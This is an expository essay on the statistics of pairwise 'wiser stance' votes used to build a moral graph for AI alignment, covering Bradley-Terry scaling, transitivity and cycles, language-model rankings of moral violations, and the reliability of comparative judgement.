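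The correlation between the two scales was only 0.51, so either scale accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the other. Stone calls the similarity remarkable, but it is weak agreement for a ranking that a developer might want to build into an AI system and keep for years. Neither group of students need have answered carelessly, since law and custom had changed. A scale of wisdom would probably need repeating for the same reason.

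### Curiosity, family environment and discipline

Suppose 40 people vote on each pair of three stances from the parenting scenario. Curiosity beats discipline 30 to 10, a healthy family environment beats discipline 28 to 12, and curiosity beats family environment 22 to 18. These votes are invented. In the actual trial, participants judged neither curiosity nor family environment wiser than the other.

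The log-odds are ln(30/10) ≈ 1.099 for curiosity over discipline, ln(28/12) ≈ 0.847 for family environment over discipline, and ln(22/18) ≈ 0.201 for curiosity over family environment. To get the strength of a stance, we add up its log-odds against the others, with a minus sign where it lost, and divide by the number of stances:

- curiosity: (1.099 + 0.201) / 3 ≈ 0.43
- family environment: (0.847 − 0.201) / 3 ≈ 0.22
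- discipline: (−1.099 − 0.847) / 3 ≈ −0.65

We divide by three rather than two because each stance also counts as tied with itself, with log-odds of 0. The strengths add up to zero. The gap between curiosity and discipline is 1.08, so the model predicts that curiosity wins 1/(1 + *e*^−1.08), or 74.7%, of the time. The table compares all three predictions with the votes. It also includes the predictions from Case V, which we calculated in the same way but with bell-curve units instead of log-odds.

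| Comparison | Votes | Bradley-Terry | Case V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity over discipline | 75% | 74.7% | 74.7% |
| Family environment over discipline | 70% | 70.4% | 70.3% |
| Curiosity over family environment | 55% | 55.4% | 55.3% |

The excellent fit is only weak evidence for the scale, because three stances have just two independent gaps. Two of the three results fix the scale, and only the third can contradict it. The third result would also have to be far off for the conflict to be detectable. Discipline won slightly more votes against family environment than against curiosity, which suggests that family environment is weaker than curiosity. Yet if family environment had beaten curiosity 28 to 12, the conflict would still be within the range of chance (*p* ≈ 0.07). The test is much harder to pass with ten stances, because 45 results have to fit nine gaps.

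Averaging works when every pair has about the same number of votes. Otherwise, software finds the strengths that make the actual votes most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. At those strengths, each stance's predicted total of wins equals its actual total. In this example, the two methods give almost identical strengths.

The order of the top two stances is uncertain. The gap of 0.22 between curiosity and family environment has a 95% margin of error of about 0.53, and discarding seven of the 120 votes would be enough to reverse their order. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) applies this kind of test to Bradley-Terry rankings of language models, which use far more votes, and finds that their top places can be just as easy to change. Using the whole scale reduces the margin slightly, from 0.62 with the direct votes alone,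 because the votes comparing each stance with discipline are indirect evidence about how the two compare with each other.

A gap on such a scale measures how consistently people choose one stance over the other, not how much wiser they think it is. If nearly everyone thought one stance was very slightly wiser, the gap would be huge. One extra drink a week had this effect in the kidney survey by McElfresh and colleagues when participants had to choose. Unstable answers shrink the gap, even if nobody has changed their view. For example, noise that reduces a 70% majority to 64% lowers the gap from 0.85 to about 0.6.

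The zero point is arbitrary too. Adding 5 to all three strengths would leave every prediction the same, so the scale can't show whether any stance is wise, only which ones people judge wiser than others.

### What the model assumes

The most basic assumption is that stances lie on a single dimension, so each has one strength regardless of which stance it is compared with. If A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, then A should beat C at least as often as the more lopsided of the two results. This is stronger than ordinary transitivity, which requires only that A usually beats C. For example, if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, but A beats C only 65% of the time, the order is intact but the rule is broken. A cycle, in which C usually beats A, breaks the rule completely because no set of strengths can reproduce it.

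Failures of this kind appear in the residuals, the differences between the actual and predicted votes. A few moderate residuals are normal. If one stance does much better than predicted against every card about duties and much worse against every card about feelings, people are probably using more than one standard.

Makur and Singh developed a formal test of whether votes fit a model. They estimate the strengths from half of the votes, measure how far the other half departs from the predictions, and compare this misfit with that of simulated votes that follow the model exactly. They applied the test to a public leaderboard where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. Thurstone's model and Bradley-Terry both described the votes well for sets of up to about nine chatbots. With 21 chatbots, the misfit exceeded the test's threshold in about 60% of random splits of the data, compared with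 about 10% for the smaller sets.

Some of that misfit may be unrelated to dimensions, because the test counted "A shown first" and "B shown first" as separate comparisons. A preference for whichever answer came first would therefore also look like a failure of the model. The result is still a reason to build separate scales for small sets of stances that compete in the same context, and to doubt a single scale for all 85.

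The model also treats every vote as independent. Forty votes from 40 people carry more information than ten votes each from four people, but the standard formulas give both the same margin of error. The problem can be detected by checking whether each person's residuals resemble each other. Organisers can get a more accurate margin by repeatedly drawing random samples of people, keeping each person's votes together, and measuring how much the strengths vary between samples. A story that everyone reads is harder to deal with because it can push all the votes on a pair the same way. If it pushes them towards the stance that was already ahead, the effect can be undetectable in the residuals.

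*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) mentions a related assumption, that the choice of which items to compare does not depend on their strengths. The trial does not meet this assumption, because GPT-4 selected the pairs as likely improvements.

### Judges who disagree with the scale

Under the model, everyone has the same underlying order in mind and votes differ only by noise, so someone who votes for discipline has had an unusual impression that day. Thurstone developed his theory for one person who judges the same pairs many times, then applied it to 266 people who each judged them once. He admitted that this was "a weak point in the argument". A 75% vote for curiosity could mean that each person would choose curiosity three times out of four, or that three-quarters of people would always choose it. A single round of votes can't distinguish these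 cases, but asking the same people repeatedly can.

Even a scale that fits the combined votes well may not describe how individuals judge. Borg (1988), in *Revisiting Thurstone's and Coombs' scales on the seriousness of crimes and offences*, asked 80 students to compare ten offences. The combined votes fitted Thurstone's model extremely well and produced a scale similar to the earlier ones. But most of the averages combined distinct subgroups of students, who divided the offences into sets that they could not compare with one another. Borg concluded that the scale was a regularity of the population, not of individual students' judgments.

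Researchers in educational assessment look for people who depart from the common order by calculating a misfit statistic for each judge. A standard version is

infit = Σ(*x* − *p*)² / Σ*p*(1 − *p*)

where *x* is 1 if the judge chose the first item and 0 if not, and *p* is the predicted chance of that choice. The average should be about 1. A participant who went against the majority on all three pairs in the example would score 2.1, and one who went with the majority every time would score 0.5.

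With so few answers per person, a high score means little. If 500 people judged these three pairs and all of them followed the model, about 17 would go against the majority three times by chance. Jones and Davies (2023), in *Comparative judgement in education research*, describe a common rule that flags any judge whose score is more than two standard deviations above the average. They call the cut-off arbitrary and have found that removing the flagged judges can cause others to be flagged. They rarely find the statistic informative and advise against reporting it, though they acknowledge that other researchers have found it useful.

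Deleting people's votes calls for even more care when they are judging moral stances. A teacher who ranks essays in reverse order has probably misunderstood the task, but someone who thinks discipline is wiser than curiosity may have understood it, and deleting their votes would make the crowd look more united than it is. Organisers could use the statistic to decide whom to interview, and delete only the votes of people who fail an attention check or always choose the card on the left.

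### Gaps in the network and infinite strengths

A scale requires a chain of comparisons linking every pair of stances. If people compare three parenting cards with each other and three honesty cards with each other, but never a parenting card with an honesty card, the comparisons don't determine the distance between the two groups. Software may still score all six cards on one list, but the order across the groups would be meaningless.

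Connecting 85 stances takes at least 84 arrows, and the trial's graph has 100. If the stances are all connected, only 16 arrows are left that could contradict the scale, although votes on pairs without an arrow could provide some further checks. Each arrow also belongs to a particular context, so many stances may not be connected within a single context.

Even if the comparisons connect all the stances, some estimates may not be finite. If curiosity won all 40 votes against each of the other two stances, a higher strength would always fit the votes better, so its best estimate would be infinite. The mathematician Lester Ford showed in 1957 that all the estimates are finite only if each group has at least one win against the other, however we divide the items into two groups.

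Unanimous pairs cause trouble in Case V too, because a 100% vote also corresponds to an infinite gap. *Scaling the perception of crime severity using Thurstone's method of paired comparisons*, a thesis from Massey University in New Zealand in which 78 people compared ten crimes, reports earlier advice to treat votes of 98% or more as missing data, which discards some of the clearest results.

The alternative is regularisation, which pulls extreme strengths back towards the middle. A simple form adds half a vote to each side, which turns a result of 40 to 0 into log-odds of ln(40.5/0.5) ≈ 4.4. Adding a quarter of a vote instead would give 5.1. The votes show that curiosity is far ahead, but the size of its lead depends on the remedy, so organisers should not draw conclusions from it.

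### Adding position and ties

The basic model does not account for the advantage of appearing first or for people who think neither stance is wiser, but both are easy to add. With the position effect included, the log-odds that a stance wins are *u*₁ − *u*₂ + *δ* when it appears first and *u*₁ − *u*₂ − *δ* when it appears second.

Suppose curiosity's 30 votes against discipline were 16 out of 20 when its card came first and 14 out of 20 when it came second. The log-odds are 1.386 and 0.847. Half their sum gives a gap of 1.12, and half their difference gives *δ* ≈ 0.27, so the first of two equally strong cards would win 57% of the time. With only 40 votes, the margin of error for *δ* is about 0.73, so this pair alone doesn't establish that order matters. But the model uses the same *δ* for every pair, so a few hundred votes across many pairs would give a much better estimate.

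This works only if the order of the stances varies. Fang and colleagues explain that a feature that always accompanies an item becomes part of the item's strength. If every story about these two stances ends with curiosity, we cannot use the votes on that pair to separate the advantage of coming last from the appeal of curiosity.

*LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of where people would prefer to see advertisements in chatbot answers, uses a formula with both terms. Roger Davidson proposed the term for ties in 1970, and Davidson and Robert Beaver added the term for order in 1977. The three possible results are in the proportions

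1 wins : 2 wins : tie = *e*^(*u*₁ + *δ*) : *e*^*u*₂ : *ν*√(*e*^(*u*₁ + *δ*) × *e*^*u*₂)

where stance 1 appears first and *ν* measures how readily people declare a tie. To turn the proportions into probabilities, we divide each by the sum of the three.

If 20 people choose curiosity, 8 choose discipline and 12 say neither is wiser, then, ignoring position, the gap is ln(20/8) ≈ 0.92 and *ν* is 12/√(20 × 8) ≈ 0.95. The model would then predict ties in 32% of answers about two equally strong stances, and in 15% if one stance won 25 times as often as it lost. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) shows that Davidson's formula is equivalent to a two-step decision in which people first decide whether to name a winner and then choose one. They are more likely to name a winner when the gap is wide.

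The term for ties assumes that people decline to name a winner less often as the gap between two stances grows. That may be wrong for moral stances, since people can also decline because the cards are about different things, however large the gap. Organisers should therefore apply the term only to "neither is wiser" answers, and exclude "they concern different things" and "I don't know". If the predicted number of ties is still far off for some pairs, closeness is probably not why people decline to choose between them.

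### The same formula in reward models

Developers who train language models on human comparisons commonly use the Bradley-Terry formula as well. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents it as the standard way to train a reward model. The main difference is that a reward model doesn't store a separate strength for each item. It calculates a score from the text of the request and the response, so it can also score responses that nobody has compared. For each comparison, training reduces the quantity

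−ln(1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)))

where *r*₁ is the score of the response that the person chose and *r*₂ the score of the other. The quantity is small when the chosen response is well ahead. In effect, training is a logistic regression on the differences between scores.

Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly describes it as a local approximation to a complicated process, and warns that the scores are not absolute measurements. A reward model's ability to learn depends on the comparisons. If every rejected response is obviously bad, the model may learn to recognise a poor format but not a subtle falsehood. A set of values cards would have the same weakness if the losing stance were always crude.

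Sun and Shen (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that developers don't need the exact formula, because a reward model only has to put responses in the right order. They propose ordinary classifiers as an alternative and compare the approaches in more than 12,000 experimental set-ups. Their argument holds when a developer generates several responses and keeps the best. It is less convincing for reinforcement learning, which maximises the average score. The order of responses alone can't tell us whether a model that always gives a decent answer is better than one that gives an excellent answer half the time and a terrible one otherwise.

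The more serious objection is that people have different values. According to *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), if everyone shared the same values and chose as the model describes, enough comparisons would recover the true value of each option, up to the arbitrary zero. That guarantee disappears when voters' values differ. Developers can't sort people into groups and estimate a scale for each, because each person may contribute only one comparison. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that a reward model trained on mixed votes implicitly weighs people's interests against each other by a rule nobody chose.

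*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying which types of people are in the crowd requires rankings of three or more options, not just pairwise votes. Organisers of a moral graph could collect such rankings fairly easily by asking each person to rank three cards from the same context instead of judging three stories.

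## Looking for cycles

Suppose a crowd judges curiosity wiser than a healthy family environment, a healthy family environment wiser than discipline, and discipline wiser than curiosity. Majority votes can form a cycle like this even when every participant is consistent, so the cycle alone does not show that participants are confused. Organisers need to check whether individual participants' judgments also form cycles.

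### Consistent people, circular votes

Three participants are enough to produce the cycle.

| Participant | Wisest | Second | Least wise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Curiosity | Family environment | Discipline |
| Ben | Family environment | Discipline | Curiosity |
| Carla | Discipline | Curiosity | Family environment |

Anna and Carla judge curiosity wiser than family environment, Anna and Ben judge family environment wiser than discipline, and Ben and Carla judge discipline wiser than curiosity. The French mathematician Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. None of the three has made a mistake, so asking them to think harder wouldn't necessarily remove the cycle.

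Klingefjord and colleagues expect cycles on questions that are really about power, where one side can win only if the other loses. They suggest responding with personalised models or another method, such as voting. But Anna, Ben and Carla may have no conflict of interest and may only weigh the stances differently. Their cycle also came from voting on pairs, so the organisers would need a different voting rule to break it.

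One person can produce the same pattern over time. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, describe an academic whose student always offers her two of three meeting places. She teaches in a different building on each of three days and picks whichever place is nearer to that day's building. Over a term, she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. Her rule never changes, and it gives a clear ranking on any given day. Similarly, a participant might think of a small child in one comparison and a teenager in the next, which is a good reason to state the context precisely.

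### What transitivity requires of the votes

Because answers vary, researchers have to state transitivity as a rule about percentages. Weak stochastic transitivity, the most lenient of the usual majority rules, requires that if at least half of the answers favour A over B and at least half favour B over C, then at least half favour A over C. *CurmElo*, a paper on rankings from forced choices, also lists a moderate version, in which the majority for A over C must be at least as large as the smaller of the other two majorities. Strong stochastic transitivity requires it to be at least as large as the larger of the two, and votes that follow the Bradley-Terry model always meet this rule.

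The mixture model takes a different approach. It assumes that each answer comes from some consistent ranking, but that the ranking can differ between people or between occasions. This still limits the votes. Anyone whose ranking does not put A above C must reject either A over B or B over C, so the share of people who reject A over C can't exceed the shares who reject the other two added together. With *P*(AB) as the share who choose A over B, this gives

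*P*(AB) + *P*(BC) − *P*(AC) ≤ 1

which researchers call the triangle inequality. For up to five stances, votes that satisfy every such inequality are compatible with a mixture of rankings. Larger sets have to meet further conditions.

Suppose 70% judge A wiser than B and 65% judge B wiser than C. The table shows what each rule then implies about A versus C.

| Rule | Share who should judge A wiser than C |
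|---|---|
| Mixture of consistent rankings | At least 35% |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | At least 50% |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | At least 65% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least 70% |
| Bradley-Terry | About 81% |

The mixture model is sometimes stricter than weak transitivity, although it looks like the easiest condition to meet. If 90% choose A over B and 90% choose B over C, the mixture model requires at least 80% to choose A over C. A result of 70% would satisfy weak transitivity but still show that some answers did not come from any consistent ranking. Conversely, Anna, Ben and Carla's votes fit the mixture model but violate weak transitivity.

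A moral graph needs at least weak transitivity, because organisers want to know which stance the crowd considers wiser overall. The mixture model instead tests whether the people in the crowd could all be consistent.

### Counting the circles in one person's answers

When someone compares every pair in a set once, we can count the circles directly. The statistician Maurice Kendall called three items that form a cycle a circular triad. Any other three items include exactly one that beats both of the others, and an item with *a* wins plays that role in *a*(*a* − 1)/2 triads. The number of circular triads among *n* items is therefore

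*d* = *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 − Σ*a*(*a* − 1)/2

Suppose a participant compares all ten pairs of five stances, and the stances win 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1 times. The five stances form ten triads. The stance with 4 wins beats both others in six of them, and the stance with 3 wins does so in another three. The remaining triad, made up of the bottom three stances, is circular. Someone who flipped a coin for every pair would produce 2.5 circular triads on average, because a random triad has a one in four chance of being circular.

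Cycles can also appear because people sometimes change their answers. If a person has a true ranking but gives their usual answer with probability *s*, independently for each pair, the chance that a triad is circular is *s*(1 − *s*). Stability averaged 86% for controversial pairs of kidney patients, which would make that chance 12%. A participant who judged every pair of five stances this way would produce about 1.2 circular triads on average, despite having a consistent ranking.

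The count can also mislead about how far someone is from a consistent ranking. One reversed answer in an otherwise consistent ranking of all 85 stances creates no circular triads if the two stances are neighbours in the ranking, but 83 if they are the top and bottom stances. Regenwetter and colleagues found the same problem in real data on gambles. The two sets of answers that clearly violated the mixture model had counts of 29 and 46, but 12 sets that did not clearly violate it had counts above 29. In *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) raise a related objection to an index invented for a neuroscience study to identify intransitive people.

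The 2023 trial provides very little evidence about cycles in any one person's judgments. Each participant judged only three stories, so even the smallest cycle could have appeared only if those stories compared the same three stances with one another. To test individuals, organisers would have to give each person every pair from a set of at least five stances (ten pairs for five stances) in one context, preferably more than once.

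### Gamblers who seemed to choose in circles

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce cycles. He designed five gambles that ranged from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. Participants saw each chance as the black part of a disc, without numbers, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. Tversky expected some people to take the larger prize when the chances looked similar and the better chance when the difference was obvious. Anyone who does this will prefer each gamble to the one with the next smaller prize, but prefer the last gamble to the first, which completes a cycle.

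Eight of 18 Harvard students showed this pattern in a first session and came back for the main experiment, where they chose between the gambles in each of the ten pairs 20 times over five weeks. One student preferred the larger prize in 75% to 85% of choices between neighbouring gambles, but chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 one only 15% of the time. Six of the eight students violated weak stochastic transitivity, five of them significantly by Tversky's statistical test. When Tversky explained transitivity to the students, they were almost certain their own preferences had been transitive.

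People could judge stances in the same way. A participant might choose the kinder stance whenever one is clearly kinder, and the more practical one otherwise. If each card in a series were slightly less kind and slightly more practical than the one before, this sensible-sounding rule would lead to a cycle.

Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne showed in 1985 that Tversky had used the wrong distribution for his test. When they corrected it, they found only one significant violation. Regenwetter and colleagues later tested the mixture model on the same data. Six students' choice percentages fell outside the model's limits, but only one student's did so by clearly more than chance could explain, and another's were borderline (*p* = 0.05).

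Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 18 students not selected for showing the pattern. Each student made 818 choices across updated versions of Tversky's gambles and two new sets. Only two of the 54 sets of results violated the mixture model significantly, and both came from the same student. With a 5% risk of a false alarm, chance alone could have produced that many. The test was reasonably powerful, detecting about 77% of violations in simulations with the same number of choices. *Risky decision making*, a 2016 article, mentions other attempts that also failed to reproduce Tversky's pattern.

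These results don't prove that everyone chose consistently. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reviews analyses that compare the evidence for a transitive model with the evidence for a model without that restriction. Across four repetitions of Tversky's experiment, these analyses found strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for just over a fifth of participants, and against the mixture model for about a quarter. Noise probably explains many of the apparent cycles, but a minority of people probably do choose in circles when researchers design the options to encourage it.

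Percentages can also hide a cycle. Someone whose choices follow a cycle in one direction half the time and in the other direction the rest of the time will choose each option in every pair 50% of the time, which satisfies every rule in the table above for votes of 50%. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) contrasts a model in which people draw a new ranking for each choice with one in which they keep the same preferences for a while and make errors. To tell these apart, organisers should keep each person's answers from one sitting together and check whether the same cycle appears in the next sitting.

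### People judging which moral violation is worse

Regenwetter later applied these methods to morality. In *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, 28 people judged conflicts between moral principles, and each person's answers were compatible with one consistent ranking plus errors, but also with a mixture of rankings. A stricter model, which allowed only a few errors around one ranking, performed poorly. A further comparison favoured the view that people's moral preferences are uncertain but transitive. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (2022) also tested whether judgments about how many civilians to sacrifice in a war follow the rules of rational choice, including transitivity.

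Regenwetter's result is probably the closest evidence for "wiser" judgments, because participants compared moral considerations with one another. It also matches the repeat tests with kidney patients and trolley problems, where most people had a usual answer but did not always give it. The result is encouraging, but a sample of 28 people can't rule out circular judgments in a small minority. The study's seven broad principles, such as fairness and loyalty, may also be easier to rank than two detailed values cards, and people may find it easier to say which of two wrongs is worse than to say which of two good stances is wiser.

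### Language models judging the same violations

Asking a language model for thousands of judgments would be much cheaper than recruiting a crowd. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether the judgments of five models form a ranking. The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick. As in the human study, the researchers compared violations of seven principles: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. Each question gave two one-sentence situations and asked which was morally worse.

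Seven principles form 21 pairs. Wasson and colleagues used six sets of situations, ranging from severe to mild, and presented every pair in both orders. This gave 12 choice sets per model and 60 in total. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, so the researchers could read off how likely it was to answer "1" or "2" without asking the same question repeatedly.

Of the 60 choice sets, 36 fitted a single ranking under weak stochastic transitivity. Only eight did when the model had to favour the higher-ranked violation with at least 90% probability in every pair, six of them from GPT-5.2. The mixture model fitted 13 sets. Coin flips would produce a consistent ranking of seven principles only about once in 400 times, so the models' choices were far from random.

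However, the rankings depended heavily on the order of the two situations. Reversing it changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 cases. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in the original order and as the second least serious in the reversed order. A ranking can be transitive and still reflect this bias. If the questions always list authority before fairness and fairness before loyalty, a model that always picks the first situation will produce a transitive ranking, and reversing the order within each question will reverse that ranking.

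The figures of 36 out of 60 for the models and 28 out of 28 for people are not directly comparable. The researchers read the models' probabilities exactly, so a probability of 49.9% on the wrong side of a ranking could count as a violation. For people, they could only test whether the violations were larger than chance would explain. The models also answered without reasoning first, between January and April 2026, and newer models that reason before answering may be more consistent.

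### How averaging can create a ranking

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 choice sets, as researchers often do. Four of the five models now satisfied both weak transitivity and the mixture model. All four ranked physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least serious, as most people in Regenwetter's study had. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the model's separate choice sets. Gemini's averaged choices fitted the mixture model even though none of its separate choice sets did.

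An invented example with three violations and two presentation orders shows how this can happen.

| Presentation | A worse than B | B worse than C | A worse than C | Ranking, worst first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 40% | 90% | 80% | B, A, C |
| Reversed order | 90% | 40% | 80% | A, C, B |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 80% | A, B, C |

The averaged ranking is transitive and looks fairly decisive, but the model never gave that ranking in either order. Averaging over both orders is a reasonable way to cancel a position bias, but it is a mistake to treat the result as a ranking the model uses in individual decisions.

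Averaging may also have made the human results look more orderly. Wasson and colleagues cite Regenwetter's study as an example of research that combines answers across different items. A moral graph also combines many people's answers, so its order may match the views of very few participants.

Agreement between the averaged rankings is weak evidence that a model would judge individual cases as people do, which matters to a developer who wants to replace a crowd with a model. The shared ranking is also hard to interpret, because in all six sets people had rated the situations involving physical harm as more severe than those involving disloyalty. The models may have been responding to severity rather than the principle.

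Asking a model the same question more often doesn't solve the problem either. In this set-up, the same prompt always returns the same probabilities, so a thousand answers provide no more evidence than reading those probabilities once. A developer should vary the order and wording, check each version separately, and leave out any pair for which the stance judged wiser changes between versions. If few pairs remain, the model can't replace the crowd for that set of stances. Even if many remain, the developer still needs human votes on a sample of pairs to see whether the model's answers match the public's.

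### A cycle that disappears in the scale

Suppose 40 people vote on each pair of three stances. A beats B by 24 to 16, B beats C by 23 to 17, and C beats A by 22 to 18. The majorities form a cycle, but the Bradley-Terry strengths don't show it. With the averaging method from the parenting example, they are

- A: (0.405 − 0.201) / 3 ≈ 0.07
- B: (−0.405 + 0.302) / 3 ≈ −0.03
- C: (−0.302 + 0.201) / 3 ≈ −0.03

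An organiser who looks only at the strengths would conclude that people find the three stances about equally wise, with A very slightly ahead. The cycle shows up only in the residuals, the differences between the actual and predicted vote shares. The model predicts that A gets about 53% of the votes against B, but A got 60%. It also predicts that C loses to A with about 47%, but C won with 55%.

Three ties would explain these votes just as plausibly. If people had no preference in any of the three pairs, the majorities would still form a cycle about a quarter of the time. This is a serious risk when people consider two stances on a par but have to choose one, and Regenwetter and colleagues recommend letting people say they have no preference.

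The number of votes the organisers need depends on what they want to show. If the percentages stayed the same, about 60 votes per pair would be enough to conclude that the three results don't fit a Bradley-Terry scale. About 110 would be enough to show that the pairs are not all ties, but that would also be true if one pair had a clear majority and the other two were tied. Establishing the cycle requires all three majorities to be clearly above 50%. The narrowest is 55%, which takes about 385 votes, nearly ten times the original number.

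Even then, the participants could all be consistent. The shares round the loop are 60%, 57.5% and 55%, which add up to 172.5%. Each consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three judgments, so the total can be as high as 200% under the mixture model. Organisers would have to test individuals to find out whether anyone's own judgments formed a cycle.

### Is the moral graph coherent?

Klingefjord and colleagues describe the trial's result as "a coherent graph with only one small cycle". In the first report, the Meaning Alignment Institute defined "coherent" as meaning that the graph doesn't point in conflicting directions that cancel each other out. To judge whether one cycle among 100 arrows is good evidence of this, we need to know how many cycles would appear if the arrows meant nothing.

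Suppose we place 100 arrows at random among the 3,570 pairs of stances and flip a coin for the direction of each. There are 98,770 ways to choose three stances, and the chance that arrows join all three pairs is

(100 × 99 × 98) / (3,570 × 3,569 × 3,568) ≈ 0.0000213

Multiplying these gives about 2.1 triangles. Two of the eight ways to point the arrows in a triangle form a cycle, so we would expect about 0.53 three-step cycles. The same calculation gives the expected number of longer cycles.

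| Steps in the loop | Expected loops, ignoring direction | Chance that the arrows form a cycle | Expected cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1/4 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 1/8 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 6.1 | 1/16 | 0.38 |

A graph with randomly directed arrows would have on average about 1.4 cycles of three to five steps, and roughly 60% of such graphs would have one or none. Finding only one small cycle is therefore weak evidence that people's judgments are transitive. Counting cycles of every length would raise the expected number to between three and four, so the absence of long cycles is slightly more informative. But long cycles often share arrows and appear several at a time, so it is less surprising for a random graph to have none.

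The calculation assumes that every pair of stances is equally likely to have an arrow. In the trial, a language model first grouped stances that could be better and worse versions of each other, so the real arrows probably cluster by theme. Clustering creates more loops. If the 85 stances fell into five themes of 17 and all the arrows stayed within a theme, we would expect about ten triangles and six short cycles. Finding only one short cycle would then be fairly good evidence of some consistent order.

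Other features of the trial make the low number of cycles less impressive. Each arrow belongs to a particular context, and arrows from different contexts can't form a real contradiction, so there were fewer opportunities for a cycle than the calculation assumes. The institute also had a policy in 2023 of leaving out arrows that would form cycles. If the organisers had already removed other cycles before they counted, the count has no value as a test.

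The stories are another problem. If GPT-4 ranked the stances fairly consistently from worse to better, most of its stories would have followed that ranking. Participants who said yes to every story would then have produced a graph with almost no cycles, and the order in it would have come from GPT-4.

Anyone with the published graph could replace the assumption about clustering with a better comparison. They would keep every arrow in its place and context, reverse a random selection, count the cycles, and repeat the process several thousand times. If nearly all the random versions had more cycles than the original, the directions would clearly follow some order. To show that the order came from the participants, researchers would still need votes on reversed stories and on the pairs that the organisers removed.

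### Why approval of neighbouring stances is not enough

Klingefjord and colleagues also argue for transitivity on the grounds that 89% of participants approved of where their own stance was placed, between a less wise neighbour and a wiser one.

Participants judged whether their own stance (B) was fairly placed between a wiser neighbour (A) and a less wise one (C). Someone who agrees that it was may accept that A is wiser than B and that B is wiser than C. Transitivity requires that A is then also wiser than C, but nobody asked participants to compare those two. Participants whose stances form a cycle could all approve of their positions, because each stance in a cycle also has a wiser neighbour and a less wise one.

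The graph contains few direct tests of whether judgments stay consistent along a chain. The random version with 100 arrows would have about 115 chains of two arrows, and a third arrow would connect the ends of only about three of them. When the organisers let votes build on one another along a chain, they nearly always assume the result of a comparison that the graph does not contain.

A better test would take 20 such chains and ask 100 new participants to compare the two ends of each in the original context. Organisers should leave out the stories or use them in both directions, and collect new votes on the two original arrows in the same format. If those votes are about 70% and 65%, a direct vote of around 80% would support both transitivity and a single scale. A direct vote of around 60% would keep the order but violate strong stochastic transitivity, so organisers should not treat the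 distance between the ends as the sum of the two steps. If many of the direct votes fell clearly below 50%, organisers should stop passing votes along chains.

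## Measuring the scale's reliability and deciding how many judgments to collect

Even if one crowd's votes fit a scale well and contain no cycles, another crowd of the same size might put the stances in a different order. Nobody has repeated the 2023 trial, so we don't know whether another 500 Americans would draw the same arrows. Researchers know much more about how reliable rankings of school essays are, because teachers and examiners have ranked essays by the same kind of comparison for years.

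### How schools use comparative judgement

Comparative judgement builds a scale from many decisions about which of two pieces of work is better. For example, several teachers might each view different pairs of essays on a screen and pick the better essay in each pair. Software then fits the Bradley-Terry model to all their decisions. Jones and Davies explain that the judges usually need no training and get only a short question, such as which is "the better writing". Researchers like the method for qualities that are hard to break down into a marking scheme, such as a student's understanding of a concept. Wisdom also seems hard to break down in this way.

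In education, researchers first used the method to compare the difficulty of exam papers, and schools in England now use it to assess children's writing. No More Marking, the largest platform, asks schools to compare each essay 20 times. Each comparison involves two essays, so a school with 100 essays makes 1,000 comparisons. In *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022) object that the method is spreading, even to high-stakes tests, despite fairly little research on it. Still, the method has been studied far more in education than on moral stances, and enough researchers have shared their raw data for others to check how repeatable the results are.

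### One number for the whole scale

Scale separation reliability (SSR) estimates how much of the spread in a fitted scale is real and not estimation error. The formula is

SSR = (*SD*² − *MSE*) / *SD*²

where *SD*² is the variance of the estimated strengths and *MSE* is the average of their squared standard errors. A value near 1 means that the errors are tiny compared with the differences between items, and a value of 0 means that error alone could explain the whole spread. Researchers have usually accepted anything above 0.7.

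The standard error of one item's strength is

*SE* = 1 / √(Σ*p*(1 − *p*))

where the sum covers every comparison that includes the item, and *p* is the predicted chance that it wins. Each further comparison makes the standard error smaller, and a close contest reduces it more than a lopsided one.

In the invented parenting example, where 40 people voted on each pair, the strengths were 0.43 for curiosity, 0.22 for a healthy family environment and −0.65 for discipline. Their variance is about 0.33. The standard errors are 0.24, 0.23 and 0.25, so *MSE* is about 0.058, and SSR is (0.33 − 0.058)/0.33 ≈ 0.82. If the real differences stayed the same, ten votes per pair would give an SSR of about 0.54, and 160 would give about 0.95.

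The SSR of 0.82 is high only because discipline scores so far below the other two stances. The order of the top two, curiosity and family environment, is still uncertain. Adding a fourth stance that nearly everyone rejects would raise the SSR further without helping anyone decide which of those two ranks higher.

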